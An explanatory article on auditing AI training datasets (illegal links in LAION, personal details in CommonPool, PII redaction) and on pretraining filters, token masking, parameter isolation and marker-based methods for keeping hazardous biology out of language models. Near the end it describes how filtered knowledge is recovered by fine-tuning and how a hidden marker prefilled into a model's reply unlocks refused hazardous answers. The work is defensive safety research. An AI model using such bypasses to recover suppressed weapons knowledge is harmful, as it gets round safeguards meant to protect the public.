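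Thiel's short list matched more links than the two enormous ones, presumably because much of it came from his search of this dataset. The two organisations' lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links LAION removed, so almost half would have stayed if LAION had relied on those lists alone. Some of the missed links probably led to images that had been resized or saved again, which changes a cryptographic hash but not necessarily a perceptual one.

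The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many links all three lists missed. The figures imply that the organisations' lists matched about 625 of the 1,714 links on Thiel's list, or 36%. If they also matched 36% of all the suspect links in the dataset, there were about 3,100, some 900 more than LAION removed. The true number could well be higher, because the estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, when both depended heavily on images that child-protection organisations had already catalogued.

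LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links and, on that basis, rejects claims of many thousands. This conclusion is fair for links to material its partners had catalogued, but not for links to uncatalogued images or altered copies.

Many people already had copies of the old dataset, and LAION's method for cleaning them up is useful for other audits. Sending people a list of the illegal links would have been dangerous, so LAION told them to compare their copy with the new release and delete any links the new release lacked. LAION had removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which ones were illegal. LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, one day before publication. An auditor who finds illegal material in a public dataset should normally warn its maintainers first, so that they can take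 it down before publicity leads people to look for it.

### Personal details in CommonPool

When Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool in 2025, they had no list of known items to match, so they combined sampling, automatic search and reading. They downloaded a random subset of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the dataset. To find résumés, they narrowed the subset as follows.

1. A text-recognition program extracted any writing in the pictures, and a search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still online.
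2. The researchers looked at these and kept 805 that were legible and did not obviously show an invented person.
3. For each one, they looked for a public profile or news item with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title and a graduation year. They confirmed 168.

Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives an estimated 168,000 résumés in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search used English words and the researchers counted only people they could find online.

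They needed a much smaller sample for faces because unblurred faces were common. They ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and CommonPool's own detector had not. Of these, 854 showed real human faces, 357 were drawings and 234 were mistakes. This implies that the automatic blurring missed between 100 million and 119 million images with faces. Faces that both detectors missed would add to that total. Most of the missed faces they found were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels. Although the sample contained only one in every 128,000 images, the estimate is accurate to within about 10%.

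The audit also found personal details that a search of only the pictures and captions would miss. Cameras and phones often save a photo's location in the image file. About 102,000 files in the subset had location tags, and 29% of those that the researchers rechecked gave precise coordinates. At that rate, the full dataset would contain around 29 million images with precise coordinates.

CommonPool is a list of links to pictures, so its developers couldn't blur the faces directly. Instead, they published the position of every detected face, and the download program blurs those areas unless the user switches this off. But anyone who wants a collection of faces can use the same positions to crop them from the pictures.

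Links also go dead or change. By April 2025, 21% of the links in the subset no longer worked, although all of them had worked two years earlier, so Hong and colleagues couldn't examine everything that earlier users of CommonPool had trained on.

### Finding and redacting personal details in text

Most systems find personal details in text by pattern matching. A pattern for American phone numbers, for example, might look for three digits, three digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. Elazar and colleagues searched their ten corpora this way, then checked 100 random matches of each type by hand. The table gives the precision they found in five of the corpora.

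| Corpus | E-mail addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 99% | 92% | 56% |
| RedPajama (mostly web pages) | 100% | 94% | 30% |
| mC4-en (web pages) | 92% | 66% | 44% |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 43% | 65% | 48% |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 94% | 7% | None found |

The same patterns work well on one corpus and badly on another. In image captions, 93% of supposed phone numbers were something else. Developers who report a detector's precision should therefore say which text they tested it on, and auditors should repeat the test on each major source.

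More elaborate tools add a program that recognises names and addresses from context. Hong and colleagues found that one of these, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged random strings of digits and letters as identity or bank account numbers. They treated its results as suggestions to check by eye, which is feasible for a few thousand images but not for a whole corpus.

When a developer redacts personal details, false matches damage the text. If the pattern used to find e-mail addresses in the Pile is 43% precise, more than half of the replacements would destroy something else, perhaps a line of code. Missed details leave people exposed, and Hong and colleagues point out that a tool failing on 0.1% of CommonPool's entries could affect millions of people. They also cite research suggesting that a model may memorise the personal details that remain after redaction.

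Replacing the obvious identifiers doesn't necessarily make a person anonymous. A page that mentions "the only paediatrician" in a named village identifies her without giving her name, phone number or address, and pattern matching would not catch it.

The precision figures don't show how many details the patterns missed. To measure recall, an auditor can read a random sample of redacted documents and count the details that remain. A quicker test is to insert a thousand invented phone numbers and addresses, in the formats of many countries, into copies of real documents and run the redaction program on them. The share it removes estimates its recall on those formats. The auditor should not tell the developer which formats the test uses, because the developer could adjust the program to pass.

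## Building a filter for dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge has no fixed format that a program can match, as a phone number does, so a filter has to judge the content of hundreds of millions of documents without using much compute. The best-documented attempt is the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. It first selects every document that contains at least two of 6,178 keywords, and a small classifier then decides which of those documents to remove. The researchers tried several versions on about 410 million pretraining documents and 89 million annealing documents.

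| Version | Method in pretraining | Method in annealing | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Keywords only | Keywords only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Keywords only | Keywords, then classifier | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra-weak filter | Keywords, then classifier with a high threshold | Keywords, then classifier with a high threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% |

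### Defining the target

Anyone building a filter has to decide which knowledge to remove and which neighbouring knowledge to keep. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep general biology and remove the knowledge covered by the biology part of WMDP, an existing test. That part covers six topics, including dual-use virology, bioterrorism, the genetic engineering of viruses, and pathogens altered to be more dangerous. Using the test meant they did not have to define the boundary themselves. They acknowledge that a developer releasing a real product would have to define it, and that doing so usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

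A filter can change a great deal depending on how it treats neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from small models while keeping biology, so they needed a working definition of the boundary between the two. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) filtered biology out of English Wikipedia in two ways. One filter dropped only the biology articles, and the other also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The broader filter catches biology that appears under other headings, but it also discards much more harmless text.

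Even with a clear definition, a classifier detects text *about* a subject, whereas the builder wants to remove text that *teaches* the model the subject. Rathi and Radford point out that some documents improve a model's abilities in a subject without containing knowledge of it, while others are about the subject but teach the model very little. Their results suggest that filtering by topic works well enough for medicine. Nobody has shown this for actual weapons knowledge, where a general text on laboratory technique might matter more than an article about a weapon.

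### Collecting labelled examples

O'Brien and colleagues had the unusual advantage of starting with 24,453 papers on the dual-use topics and 66,360 on other biology, already collected for WMDP, a project that cost over $200,000. But nearly all of these were scientific papers, and a web corpus also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions. A classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in a different form, so the researchers made the examples more varied in three ways.

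- They had a small language model rewrite each dual-use paper as a lecture, an article and an exam, and did the same with some of the general biology papers.
- They added harmless documents on other subjects, such as physics, economics and law.
- They had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model from Meta, label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged.

The resulting training set had 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 were targets. Only 15,231 of the targets were original papers, and 45,801 were rewritten versions. The researchers kept all versions of a paper together when they split the data for training and testing. Otherwise, the classifier could have scored well on the test by recognising papers it had already seen in another form.

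The keyword list came from the same 15,231 papers. Llama extracted technical terms from each paper, then reviewed them and kept those that seemed relevant to biological risk on their own. The researchers also dropped any term if less than 40% of its occurrences in the biology papers were in dual-use papers. Some fairly ordinary terms remained. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", so an article about pandemic travel rules could easily contain two listed terms.

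### Comparing classifiers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several kinds of classifier for detecting content about CBRN weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, produced the harmless documents by answering harmless chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

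| Method | How it scores a document | Cost | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the document against written rules | Very high | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model applies what it learned from labelled examples | Moderate | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet predict the text, and a much better prediction from the one given harmful examples counts against the document | Very high | Lower |
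| FastText | A very simple program weighs the words and word pairs in the document | Low | Lower |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest | Not measured |

The prompted classifier was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. They then trained models on the filtered data and tested what the models knew. Using both classifiers slightly raised the models' scores on weapons-related questions instead of lowering them. The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone, and at the chosen threshold it reduced the model's above-chance score by about a third.

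Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, so the best classifier on one kind may not be the best on the other. Second, the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, because the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the documents and judged them. The lead was also small, at 0.02.

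Another drawback of the usual two-step arrangement is that the second classifier sees only the documents the first one flagged. It can put documents back into the corpus but can't catch any that the first one missed, so it improves the filter only if the documents it puts back are mostly harmless. Chen and colleagues also tried using the list of names alongside the fine-tuned classifier, so that either could flag a document. This can catch more of the targeted documents, but it brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with those names.

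Developers should test a classifier on documents from the corpus it will filter. Rathi and Radford came closer to this by testing their document classifier on pages from the web collection they used for pretraining. It scored an F1 of 0.941, although another language model had supplied the labels.

### Why rare targets call for two stages

Because dangerous documents are rare, most documents that a single classifier flags may be harmless. If a corpus of a million documents has 1,000 dangerous ones, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 950 of them, along with 9,990 harmless documents.

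Now suppose a second, more careful classifier checks only the flagged documents. It flags 96% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Documents read | Dangerous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 1,000,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95% |
| After the second stage | 10,940 | 912 | 500 | 65% | 91% |

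The second classifier reads about 1% of the corpus, so it can use about 90 times as much compute per document as the first without using more in total. It restores about 9,500 harmless documents to the corpus, along with 38 dangerous ones. The 50 dangerous documents that the first classifier missed never reach the second, so the first should favour recall even if its precision is poor. The 5% error rate is probably optimistic, because the second classifier tends to wrongly flag the same harmless documents as the first.

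Precision can be even worse in practice. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier rated the harmfulness of web documents from 0 to 5 and gave 1.0% of them the top score. When Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, rechecked 975 of these, it confirmed the top score for 2.7% and judged 61% benign. Typical mistakes included domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety sheets. In their main experiments, the researchers added comments to flagged documents instead of removing them, so they could tolerate many false alarms. They note that the recheck can't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

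O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall in tests, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another. Shilov and colleagues cite the 44% figure as evidence of the method's high false-positive rate. Precision on real pretraining data is probably lower, because more than a third of the documents in both test sets were targets. A better estimate comes from 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama labelled. The published counts imply that Llama classified only about 11% of them as targets. If this sample was typical, around 30 million of the 35 million documents that the keyword list removed from the pretraining data were harmless.

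The classifier helped considerably in annealing, where it cleared 47% of the documents that the keyword list had flagged. Using both stages throughout would have added 0.83% to the training computation, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% came from generating and labelling examples with Llama models. That amount doesn't grow with the size of the model being trained, so filtering should take up a smaller share of the training computation for larger models.

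Filtering looks more demanding when measured in processor time. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, which is about 19% of the 15,600 or so needed to train one model. The processors presumably stood idle or ran inefficiently for much of that time. Minder and colleagues scored 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 processor-hours without any keyword stage, about 4% of the time needed to train their 3-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. A builder should therefore plan for more than 0.83%, at least for a first attempt with a small model.

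### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to keep a dangerous document than to lose a harmless one. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, the builder should remove any document that scores above

*h* ÷ (*h* + *d*)

where *h* is the cost of losing a harmless document and *d* is the cost of keeping a dangerous one. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 for the weak filter. Under this formula, that would mean that keeping a dangerous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. But classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability, especially when targets were much more common in the training examples than they are in the corpus. A builder should check them against labelled documents before relying on the formula.

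A classifier can behave very differently at different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, the extra-weak filter removed less than half as much of the annealing data as the weak filter. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 for their own classifier, but the two classifiers' scores may not be comparable, so the higher threshold doesn't mean that their filter was more lenient. To compare filters, a reader needs each one's precision, recall and share of documents removed, all measured on the same data.

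The three groups chose their thresholds differently. O'Brien and colleagues chose one that removed about 5% of the annealing documents. Rathi and Radford picked the one with the highest F1 score on held-out web pages. Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and compared what the models knew. Their method is the most informative because it measures the result the builder cares about, but each threshold requires another pretraining run. A sensible compromise would be to compare thresholds on small models and confirm the choice on a larger one.

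The evidence mostly favours a low threshold for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the builder sets the threshold low enough to catch more targets and has enough computing power for pretraining. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, using a filter to try to keep it from learning Spanish. The filter became much less effective when it missed even a small share of the Spanish text. This may exaggerate the problem for weapons knowledge, since almost any Spanish sentence teaches some Spanish, but few documents teach a particular laboratory method. In the blog post on their filter, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that removing too little is the more common concern, because their models still performed well when the filter removed a lot of harmless text.

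Long documents need a separate check because a filter that scores them in chunks has more chances to flag them wrongly. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a harmless document of 20 chunks 18% of the time. The filter could then remove books and theses much more often than short web pages. The builder can detect this by comparing removal rates for documents of different lengths.

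### Reviewing what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues published examples of documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data. Some were on topic or close to it, such as a paper on hepatitis B. Others were clearly off topic, such as a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They found that most of the removed documents they saw from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were likely false positives. The classifier also made mistakes on translation exercises, probably because it had been trained only on English.

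They read only a few documents from each source and never measured the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, citing the difficulty of labelling large amounts of data. But a random sample of a few hundred removed documents from each source would give a useful estimate. A strong language model could label most of the sample, as in the recheck by Minder and colleagues, if subject experts also labelled part of it to measure the model's mistakes.

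To look for targets the filter missed, the builder should sample the roughly 90% of documents that the keyword list let through without sending them to the classifier. Running the classifier on a few million of them would take little compute, and any high scores would point to missing keywords. The builder should also have people read some documents that both stages let through, particularly ones in other languages.

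The builder can then remove bad keywords, add the mistakes to the training examples and run the filter again. Each round makes the reviewed sample less useful as a test, because the builder has tuned the filter to it. It is worth setting aside another labelled sample at the start and using it only once, to test the final version.

### Replacing the lost text

If a filter removes 8% of the documents and the builder does nothing to compensate, the filtered model trains on less text than an unfiltered one. It may also train on much less scientific text, because the filter removes science disproportionately. Either change could weaken the model in ways unrelated to the targeted knowledge, and would make a comparison with its unfiltered counterpart unfair.

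Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data so that every model saw 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter, they replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

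These replacements match the lost text well, but they are also the kept documents most likely to contain target content that the filter missed, and adding them increases their weight in training. The low threshold reduces this risk, since only documents with very low scores passed the classifier. A builder using a higher threshold should check a separate sample of the replacements before adding them.

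Minder and colleagues used another method to train the filtered model in their comparison. They left the harmful documents in place but excluded them from the loss, so the model didn't learn to predict them. This made the comparison clean, because every model processed the same documents in the same order. But the filtered model still learned from fewer tokens, since nothing replaced the excluded text.

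### Who decides what is dangerous

Each developer currently decides largely for itself what to filter. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that developers shouldn't make these decisions in isolation. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify biological data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Typical data | Proposed access |
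|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on which hosts an animal virus can infect, or how long it survives outside them | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on how viruses spread between people, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use |
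| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover privately funded research. The proposal would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when researchers need to share it quickly.

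They want rules objective enough that similar cases get similar treatment. They criticise existing US policies for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet their own levels depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They recognise that the levels are preliminary and expect the board to specify virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two developers could apply the same levels and remove different data.

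The proposal also covers only newly created data, not papers already on the web, and builders of text filters would still have to translate the levels into labels for news stories, textbooks and forum posts. Even so, shared definitions would be an improvement, because an auditor could compare a filter with an outside standard, and a developer couldn't quietly narrow what the filter is meant to catch to make its results look better.

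The same filtering technique works on any subject, so it matters who chooses what to remove. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that pretraining filters allow "the targeted suppression of information". A government could order the removal of documents about a massacre using the same technique a safety team uses to remove documents about a pathogen. Users might never notice, because a model that lacks the information can't show that anything is missing. Filtering a public dataset could also affect the models of other developers who train on it without knowing what was removed.

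This is another good reason to publish what a filter targets. A developer could state, for example, that its filter covers methods for making pathogens more transmissible, but not the history of epidemics or public health policy. Outsiders could then object to that boundary and test whether the model can still answer questions about the subjects the filter was meant to leave in.

### Records that make an audit possible

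A builder can collect most of what an auditor will need while the filter runs, but may find it impossible to reconstruct later. The most useful records are these:

- **The target.** Each version of the definition, with borderline examples, the date, and the names of the people who approved it.
- **The labels.** The source of every labelled example, the prompts given to any model that wrote or labelled examples, and how often experts agreed with the labels.
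- **The filter.** The exact code, keyword list, classifier weights and threshold, along with the alternatives the builder tried and the reasons for rejecting them.
- **The decisions.** For each document, its hash, source, number of keyword matches, classifier score and outcome, recorded separately for each training stage.
- **The reviews.** Random samples of removed and kept documents with their labels, including the sample set aside for the final test.
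- **The replacements.** Which documents the builder added or repeated to make up for those removed.

The record of decisions is the largest item, but at about 50 bytes per document, it would take up only roughly 25 gigabytes for all the pretraining and annealing documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. It would let an auditor recalculate the share removed at any threshold, by source or by length, without opening the documents. Since it also shows which documents the filter rated most dangerous, the builder should store it as securely as the removed text. For sensitive biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend logs that record who opened or changed the data, with cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering. Such logs would suit this record too.

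The records should also identify each version of the filter by its full settings, because similar names can refer to different filters. In the main results of O'Brien and colleagues, "weak filter" means keywords alone in pretraining and both stages in annealing. They also released an "e2e-weak-filter" (end-to-end) model, whose filter used both stages throughout. The end-to-end version had an overhead of 0.83% and the other 0.61%, so a reader who relies on the name alone could easily match a model with the wrong figure.

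## Filtering single tokens, and marking or isolating text instead

If a news story about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella in one clause, a filter that keeps or drops whole documents must either discard the text about farming or keep the clause. Rathi and Radford measured both problems on a public collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the unwanted subject. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so removing the pages would also discard the other half. Of all the pages, 37% were more than a tenth medical, so at least 19% would stay in the corpus with a substantial amount of medical text.

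Short passages can teach a model more than their length suggests. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. A few lines of laboratory instructions in a long forum thread might similarly teach a model a dangerous technique.

### Masking and removing tokens

In token filtering, a classifier scores every token, and the model doesn't learn to predict those that score above a threshold. Rathi and Radford tested two versions. For example, the classifier might flag "insert the catheter" in the sentence "She stopped to insert the catheter before driving home".

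- **Loss masking** lets the model read the whole sentence but trains it to predict only the unflagged words. The model may still learn something about catheters, because it uses the flagged words as context for the rest.
- **Token removal** also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the medical words. The cost is that the surrounding text makes less sense.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They counted clinical information, virology and immunology as medicine, but not epidemiology, mental illness or childcare.

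Labelling single tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder. This program breaks down a language model's internal activity at each token into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as references to pharmaceutical research. They used a language model to pick out the 600 medical features, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to catch whole phrases like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

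Running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier to do the same job with a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because the words on both sides show whether a "virus" infects people or computers. An early version with 122 million parameters in total outperformed a general-purpose model with 395 million. The final version reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, measured against the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

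### Results for medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and reported the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with 100 units of computing power predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 2 units, the slowdown is 100 ÷ 2, or 50.

For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. If these factors applied to the 47-day pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model, token removal would leave it about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained for ten minutes on the same hardware. Document filtering would leave it about as good as one trained for about a day and a half.

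The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. Computing power in this series grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model that used 7,000 times less than the largest would be smaller than any in the series. The exact number is therefore not very reliable, but the advantage over document filtering is too large to be an artefact of the extrapolation.

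Token filtering acts directly on a model's predictions of medical text, so a test of those predictions favours it. The researchers therefore also gave the largest models exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. The models also wrote free answers to common health questions, and token filtering made these far less likely to be correct (the paper reports a tenfold drop in one place and up to twentyfold in another). For example, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults.

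To test how well the filters resist tampering, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering was only slightly more robust than RMU, with recovery taking 1.5 times as much text. Recovery took 3 times as much text as with RMU after loss masking, and 13 times as much after token removal.

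Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw the same trend when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The two studies had opposite results on whether recovery takes a larger or smaller share of the original training data as models grow. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

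In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the annealing data should therefore expect much weaker results than from filtering throughout training.

### Sensitivity to bad labels

The final classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained new models on the data filtered that way. Flipping 5% of the decisions, for example, would raise the error rate to about 15%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but made little difference once it was already high.

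Random flips are probably less damaging than real mistakes, which tend to cluster. A classifier that fails to recognise one obscure technique will miss most of the passages about it, and the model could learn that technique fairly well even if the overall error rate is low.

The labels don't have to be very detailed. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly less effective as filters. When a strong token classifier was trained on the output of a weak one, it outperformed the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak one it learned from. These methods could help with weapons knowledge, where a builder may not find an autoencoder with suitable features.

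Labeling whole documents can work better than labeling single tokens, however. *DETER* (2026), a study of medical filtering in models with 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters, adds a training objective that suppresses medical ability during pretraining. Medicine was harder to relearn when this objective covered whole documents than when it covered single tokens, possibly because the token labels were noisy.

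### Isolating knowledge in removable parameters

Isolation methods keep the dangerous text in the corpus but confine what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can later delete. One training run then yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everybody else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the original method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Normally, every training example can change every parameter, but gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the example is about. Cloud and colleagues also applied the method to reinforcement learning, where *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses it to remove behaviour the developer didn't intend.

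Shilov and colleagues developed a version for removing knowledge and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology (1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units) and trained the model as follows.

1. Text labelled as biology passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved part.
2. Text confidently labelled as something else passes through with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
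3. All other text changes the whole model, as in ordinary training.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The main advantage over filtering is that labelling mistakes do less damage. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on their bilingual children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which amounts to a leakage of 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A document filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. In models of this size (64 million parameters), leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled,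 but it was higher in smaller models.

In the Wikipedia experiments, isolation removed more biology knowledge than either document filter at any given level of general knowledge, but it made training 5–6% less efficient. Models trained with isolation or the broader filter needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology. Relearning took 85 million tokens with the narrower filter and 13 million with RMU, an unlearning method. Document filtering beat unlearning by a much wider margin here than in the medical experiments, so neither margin can be assumed to hold for other subjects. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

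In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) went further by giving each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared five versions, one with no modules and four with one module each. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so it took five times as much training. The modules can also work together, so four of them allow 16 versions.

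Roland and colleagues score each version by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the unfiltered model did after 60% of its training. With complete labels, the modules and filtering removed about the same amount of knowledge. When the researchers hid half of the labels from a model with 400 million parameters, the average ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 with modules and 0.99 with filtering. Filtering therefore removed very little of the sensitive knowledge, which is a serious concern for anyone whose classifier misses half of its targets.

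A simpler method for a developer with good labels is to pretrain on filtered data and then train a LoRA add-on for each sensitive subject. This worked about as well as the modules when the labels were complete and only one add-on was active. It did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing, and the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active.

The modules worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their tampering test was mild, using about half a million tokens of text per subject. They also don't know whether later chat training would weaken the separation. Some leakage is deliberate. In the 800-million-parameter model, the sensitive text also changed the shared parameters half of the time. In an earlier experiment on children's stories,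 raising this share improved the model's general ability but left more of the unwanted knowledge after deletion.

With isolation, the corpus contains the dangerous text by design, so searching it can't show whether the released model is safe. An auditor would need to test the released weights, confirm that the developer deleted the reserved parameters, and ask how often the developer let sensitive text change the shared ones. Someone could also steal the complete model for as long as the developer keeps it.

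### Marking dangerous text and keeping the knowledge

Token Inoculation leaves hazardous knowledge in the model and controls when the model uses it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) further train a finished chat model in two stages. In the first, the model reads papers from the WMDP project, with a special marker before the roughly 40% of sentences that score as hazardous. The score depends on whether a sentence resembles text about manipulating organisms more than text about treating patients. In the second stage, the model learns to give the hazardous answer to 2,000 questions when the marker is present. It also learns to refuse 500 of the same questions when the marker is absent, as it always is for users.

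The table shows results for the main model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns cover multiple-choice questions, with general knowledge averaged over biology, virology and non-technical subjects from MMLU. The last two cover questions the model had to answer in its own words.

| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General knowledge | Ordinary virology questions refused | Answers to hazardous questions with usable dangerous detail |
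|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 3.5% |

Refusal training alone was the safest method but made the model far less useful. The model trained with RMU almost never refused, and many of its wrong answers still contained dangerous detail. Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of ordinary virology accuracy kept. On the multiple-choice questions, Token Inoculation scored 0.83 and RMU 0.69. Token Inoculation also scored best on the four other models tested, but its results varied, and Llama 3.1-8B still answered 30% of the hazardous questions correctly.

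Token Inoculation by itself protects a model only if users never hold the weights. With the marker placed at the start of its reply, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly and refused none, so anyone with the weights could recover the hazardous knowledge at once. A provider that keeps the weights private must also prevent users from writing the beginning of the model's reply. Typing the marker into a question didn't help an attacker. It made the main model refuse slightly more often and Llama 3.1-8B refuse nearly everything, including harmless questions.

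### Refusing with and without the knowledge

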